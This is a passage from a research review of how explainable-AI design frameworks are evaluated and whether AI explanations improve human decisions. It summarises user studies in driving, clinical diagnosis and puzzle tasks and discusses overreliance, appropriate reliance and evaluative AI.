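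The study came close to comparing C-XAI with ordinary user-centred design, a comparison the other studies lack. Its list of participants labels one group of seven as following a "user-centred approach" and the other as following C-XAI, and it mentions a questionnaire about designing with and without the method. But according to its description of the sessions, both groups used C-XAI, and the results do not compare them. One expert reviewer thought ordinary user-centred design might miss the errors C-XAI reveals. The study could have tested this directly by having each group use a different method on the same prescriptions.

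The sessions also began at the second step, because the company behind the screening tool had already identified what users needed. The evaluation therefore did not test the first step, which the elicitation studies suggest is hard to do completely.

### Better awareness in a driving simulator

The strongest measurements of users come from a test of a method for designing systems that support people in demanding work. Its developers used the method to design a display that warns drivers of nearby hazards. They started with what drivers need to know, decided which tasks to automate, and produced two designs, one with arrows and one that resembles a radar screen. Seventeen people then took tests in a driving simulator, which was paused while they answered questions.

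Drivers scored an average of 74 out of 100 with the radar design, 72 with the arrows and 51 with no display. Both designs did significantly better than no display. The developers had set a pass mark of 60 beforehand, a step most explainability frameworks don't require. They based it partly on George Miller's seven-item rule, which is weak support for a safety threshold. An average above 60 also doesn't mean that every driver reached 60.

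These displays showed hazards rather than explaining an AI system's reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanations. The developers also designed the displays themselves and, like XAIR's developers, did not compare them with alternatives. Two designs by skilled people worked in the simulator, but other designers might have done as well without the method.

To see whether others could use their method, the researchers asked 19 people to apply most of its steps to an app for avoiding infection on public transport. Nine were experienced professionals and ten were recent students or novices. The professionals found the method easy to learn and generally did well in the exercises, which the researchers marked. The less experienced participants found it harder and paid less attention to human limitations, although addressing those limitations is the purpose of the method.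 Nobody built the participants' designs or tested them with users. A hospital whose developers know little about human factors might therefore benefit much less from such a method than the researchers did.

### What a fair comparison would take

In a direct test, several teams would design for the same AI system and users. A random half of the teams would get the framework, and the others would get the same amount of time and some ordinary advice. New users would then work with the finished designs, without knowing which teams had made them, while the AI made some mistakes.

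*Development of a persuasive User Experience Research (UXR) Point of View* (2025) criticises Google's guidelines on explainability for offering general principles without steps to follow, and proposes cards that lead designers through the work. *The AI-DEC* (2024) provides cards that end users can use to design explanations themselves. Both papers imply that teams with cards would do better than teams with general principles. To test this, a study would need to compare cards with general principles rather than with no guidance.

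The number of teams also matters, since some teams are better than others. If the framework raises the quality of a team's design by one standard deviation, which is a large improvement, researchers would need about 17 teams in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. For an improvement half that size, they would need about 64 in each group. Recruiting more users gives a more accurate score for each design, but it can't make up for having too few teams.

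Few hospitals or aviation authorities could organise 34 professional design teams, let alone 128, but smaller tests would still help. XAIR's developers already had designs from before and after the framework, and could have shown both to users in random order. Another ten designers, given the same extra time but no framework, would have addressed the main remaining objection, that the extra time alone could explain any improvement. Similar tests could use student teams designing a ward alert, although the results might not carry over to professionals.

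The table sets out what each study compared and which link between the framework and its users' decisions remains untested.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Untested link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obaidi and colleagues, elicitation | Three ways of asking, and a list of needs introduced early or late | Number of distinct needs | Whether finding more needs leads to better explanations |
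| Obaidi and colleagues, requirements | A guideline with a tool and the same guideline without it | Writing time and developers' ratings | Whether the guideline improves requirements, and whether those lead to better explanations |
| Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, explanations | Writing by hand and writing with a guideline and a language model | Writing time and users' satisfaction | Whether users understand more or decide better |
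| XAIR, designers | Their own designs before and after learning the framework | Designers' preferences | Whether the later designs are better for users |
| XAIR, end users | Two designs made with the framework and no explanation | Users' preferences and ratings | Whether the framework made the explanations better |
| *iSee* | Nothing | Opinions of six people who work on AI systems | Whether its recommendations improve designs or decisions |
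| Naiseh | No comparison reported | Opinions of experts and design teams | Whether the method improves designs, and whether those improve reliance |
| Driver-display method | Two displays and no display | Drivers' awareness of the road | Whether other designers make better displays with the method than without it |

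## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Better explanations are of little use unless they change what people do. To test whether they do, researchers give everyone the same AI system and vary who sees explanations, or when. In many of these experiments, explanations made people follow the AI more often. Fewer experiments found that explanations helped people notice the AI's mistakes, which is what matters most in safety-critical work.

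Explanations can affect trust, understanding, accuracy and appropriate reliance, and these don't always move together.

### Explanations designed for situation awareness

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to test explanations. People worked with a robot in the video game Minecraft to build a house from 89 pieces. The robot used small decision trees to choose its actions. It gathered and crafted materials, but only the human could build. People saw either no explanation of the robot's choices, a short phrase giving its current decision, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

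In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, and the researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask them questions. Everyone could see both players' screens, and explanations did not affect perception. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, but only the tree significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves, and the researchers measured how long each team took to finish the house. They divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices according to how fast each had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display also showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing.

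The display that most improved awareness in the first experiment did not make anyone faster in the second. Paleja and colleagues suspect that experts already knew what to expect from a cooperative robot, so reading the explanations took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers split the players into groups only after finding two clusters in their building times. They had also tuned the robot to be helpful, so the experiment did not test whether people catch a robot's mistakes. Players overall still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation.

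In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) adapted Sanneman and Shah's levels to self-driving cars. Twenty people filled in an online questionnaire about five driving scenes. For each scene, an AI model had answered one sensible question and one with a false premise, such as why the car was turning right when it was going straight. The model accepted the false premise every time. Participants recognised these answers as wrong in 97 of 100 judgements, but this was easy because the questionnaire told them what the car was doing.

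All 20 participants wanted explanations before a manoeuvre rather than after, and 17 said that wrong explanations would make them feel less safe. These are opinions about imagined journeys. Nobody drove or took back control of a car, and all of them saw explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations improve awareness or driving.

### Clinicians and a biased AI

Regulators have recommended explanations partly to protect clinicians from an AI system's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations do this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients in hospital with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They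 saw an AI's predictions for six of the patients, and the researchers had deliberately made the AI biased for three of these. A random half of the clinicians also saw images explaining each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary AI raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The apparent benefit of explaining the biased predictions was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the 11.3-point loss.

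University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a useful clue, but highlighting shows only which parts of the image the model used. The clinician still has to realise that those parts are irrelevant, and then work out the diagnosis without the model's help. A written warning that the prediction depended on bone density might have worked better, though the experiment tested only image explanations.

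### The AI's answer does most of the work

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Another meta-analysis, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

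Individual experiments show the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The last gain was not significant. The review rated this study and seven others, about one in six of those it included, as having a low risk of bias.

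Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one at a time. Twenty-seven people tried to work out the missing part of a pattern in visual puzzles. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

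### More agreement, fewer errors caught

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of used cars whether sellers' prices were reasonable or too high. An AI gave each participant a verdict based on photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The AI was right 75% of the time. The table shows the results for the simplest and fullest displays, scaled to 1,000 decisions each.

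| Per 1,000 decisions | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 508 | 580 |
| Right advice rejected | 242 | 170 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 109 | 89 |
| Wrong advice followed | 141 | 161 |
| All advice followed | 649 | 741 |
| Correct decisions | 617 | 669 |

People with the fuller display trusted the AI more, meaning they followed it more often. They made 52 more correct decisions but caught 20 fewer of the AI's 250 mistakes. Researchers who measured only trust or accuracy would consider the display a success.

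The fuller display avoids 72 rejections of right advice but adds 20 acceptances of wrong advice, so it does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is over 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. In air traffic control the ratio is probably far higher, because a controller who rejects a sound proposal can usually find another safe one, but accepting a faulty one may cause a collision.

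The improvement in accuracy also depends on the AI usually being right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would lower their accuracy. On a ward where five alerts in six are false, a display that only encourages agreement would make decisions worse.

The fall in errors caught is less certain than the rise in agreement, and it was not statistically significant across all four groups. Mishra and colleagues did find that people who saw separate verdicts caught significantly fewer errors than those who didn't (35.8% against 41.9%). The difference between people who saw explanations and those who didn't was smaller (37.7% against 40.0%) and could easily be chance. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from splitting up the verdict. People treated agreement between the photographs and the details as a sign that the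 AI was right, which is reasonable in many real systems, but the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement was uninformative. People also made no use of disagreement, which is more worrying.

Explanations alone can make people follow an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, but no style improved accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.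 This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

The effect of explanations on trust ratings varies. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a review in which clear, clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or badly matched ones could leave it unchanged or lower it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, also cautions that explanations don't always increase trust.

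### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some experiments with professionals have had better results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defects in electronic products and radiologists looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Both groups did better when the AI also marked the parts of the image that led to its prediction than when it gave the prediction alone. The factory task suits this kind of explanation unusually well because a worker can look at a marked spot and see whether there is a defect.

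*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning.

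However, the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One case in 20 is five percentage points, so better advice could explain much of the 7.2-point lead. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every version of the AI was equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They note that this excludes cases in which the AI's help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning may well have helped, but an experiment that attached different explanations to the same diagnosis would test this much more clearly.

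Other positive results also have limitations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so anything that made people agree more often, even blind trust, would have looked helpful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a better test, in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations and performed better overall with explanations. But overall performance can improve while people catch fewer errors, as the used-car experiment shows.

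There is some evidence that explaining a wrong answer can help people reject it. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) describes people without medical training interpreting radiology reports. On some tasks, their first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, but seeing the AI's explanation led them to the correct one. An explanation may sometimes point people to useful information even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

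### Matching the explanation to the task

The frameworks are based on the assumption that explanations work better when they match the user's needs. To test this directly, researchers would identify what a group of users needs, design one explanation that meets those needs and one that doesn't, and compare the decisions people make with each. None of the experiments described here did this, but a few compared the same kinds of explanation across different tasks or people.

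After the staged experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 new people ten visual puzzles each. One group worked alone, while the others saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten. These groups saw the AI's answer by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave each option. Seeing the AI's answer greatly improved accuracy, but none of the additional information improved it significantly further. People with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people with probabilities, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

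The researchers then gave another 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, but the results were very different.

| Support on the logic questions | Right advice followed | AI's errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With explanations by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
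| With explanations by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's correct advice and also corrected more of its errors, so they weren't simply agreeing with it more often. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

A likely reason is that people can check a written argument about a written question line by line, but find it harder to check a verbal description of a visual pattern. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation. This would also fit the results for the factory workers, who could look directly at the marked defect.

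Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 to explain the logic questions, so the second set of explanations may have been better. Each group had only 20 people. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for errors corrected on the logic questions, which suggests a copying mistake. The second result may therefore be less certain than the first.

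The same explanation can also affect people differently. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), 274 participants saw explanations based on features, examples or both. The effects on reliance varied with participants' own performance and the complexity of the task, and the ease of interpreting the explanations did not fully account for these effects. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) likewise argues for adapting explanations to their context, even when they already follow human-centred principles. Together with the Minecraft experiment, these studies support the idea that one display won't suit everyone, but they don't show that designers can predict which display will suit whom.

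An explanation also has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. They did this poorly without help, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. A hospital could do this cheaply by recording which false alerts nurses already recognise and designing the display to help them recognise the rest.

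### What user studies rarely measure

Few studies compare explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found only four papers among 82 that explicitly compared explanation methods. A hospital choosing between explanations that list important inputs and explanations that show similar patients will therefore find little direct evidence. The reviewed studies had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Most did not report how much their participants knew about AI, although many frameworks list this as something designers should consider.

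A test of a complete system may not test its explanations. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* found that studies often neglect to evaluate the explanation itself. For example, if nurses like an accurate alert that comes with a poor explanation, researchers may credit the explanation.

Results are also difficult to compare. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) identified 30 qualities measured across 73 papers. Only 19 of the papers used an evaluation framework shared with another paper in the sample. Two studies can both report that an explanation improved "trust" even if they asked quite different questions.

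Appropriate reliance is one of the less common measures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported clinicians' trust matching the AI's ability. In three of those 11, people sometimes relied on the AI too much or looked to confirm what they already believed.

The AI in these experiments also made mistakes far more often than a good system should. It was wrong in a quarter of the used-car decisions and 40% of the puzzles, and Jabbour and colleagues used a biased AI for half of the cases with predictions. None of the experiments followed people through months of ordinary work, when they might stop reading explanations.

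### The case for proven performance

If explanations add so little, hospitals may do better to spend money proving that an AI system works. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued similarly in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify individual medical decisions.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports this view. Explanations changed clinicians' accuracy by about two percentage points at most, while the biased AI lowered it by 11. Finding the bias before clinicians used the system would have helped far more than explaining the system to them afterwards.

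Good performance could also justify leaving people out of some decisions. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that used the AI's answer to a visual puzzle when its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. But people would have corrected 31.2% of the AI's errors, down from 37.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it needs testing on new people.

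Supporters of explanations reply that a nurse can't tell from an AI's average performance whether it is right about her patient. In the air traffic example, an AI with an excellent record could still lack the information that flight C is about to climb. But this is a stronger reason to show what information the AI is using than to explain how it reasons.

Test performance can also be misleading if the test data share the model's bias, or if patients at a new hospital differ from those in the test data. Explanations can help developers find such faults before deployment, as the highlighted bones could have done, but that does not mean busy clinicians should be shown the same images.

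*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* (2026) cites a review's position that accurate but opaque systems are acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions require thorough justification. This is ethically sensible, but higher stakes don't make explanations more effective. If an explanation doesn't help clinicians catch errors, requiring it for the most dangerous decisions could give them false reassurance.

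*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends telling users what a system is for, where it fails, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it. Much of this is information about performance that a person can use while making a decision. A hospital could follow the advice by testing its alert thoroughly and then telling nurses which patients the alert does badly on.

### Evidence for and against each option

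Another response to overreliance is to stop the AI from making recommendations. In a design called evaluative AI, the system shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. Its supporters want people to weigh explanations as evidence, rather than receive them as a defence of a conclusion the AI has already reached.

In the two-minute air traffic example, the display might compare sending flight A down, turning it, and sending flight B up. Next to the option of sending A down, it would show that flight C is expected to stay at 31,000 feet. The controller would see this before the AI's preference could influence the decision.

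The evidence for evaluative AI has so far been disappointing. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made limited use of the evidence they were given. In a related study, Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of radiologists a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their answer at least 63% of the time, while radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis followed it no more than 31% of the time. This isn't a fair test of evaluative AI, because the list still ranked the options and the AI was wrong on different cases in each format. But it suggests that adding alternatives won't necessarily make people less dependent on the AI's top-ranked answer.

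People may also differ in how willing they are to examine evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. Access to evidence might lead people to rely less on the AI, or people who already rely less on it might be more likely to look for evidence.

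Withholding the AI's answer also has drawbacks. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people working alone were right 24.6% of the time, while every group that saw the AI's answer was right more than half the time. Evidence without an answer might also have raised accuracy, but it would have had to more than double it to match those groups. Weighing several options also takes time, which a nurse with a full ward may not have.

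Evaluative AI therefore seems better suited to slower decisions by people who can judge the evidence, such as a specialist reviewing an uncertain diagnosis. For urgent decisions, a hospital could use the same order as the air traffic display, showing a little evidence first and the recommendation a few seconds later. To test this, it could give some nurses this display and show others the recommendation immediately, then count how often each group followed true alerts and how often each rejected false ones.
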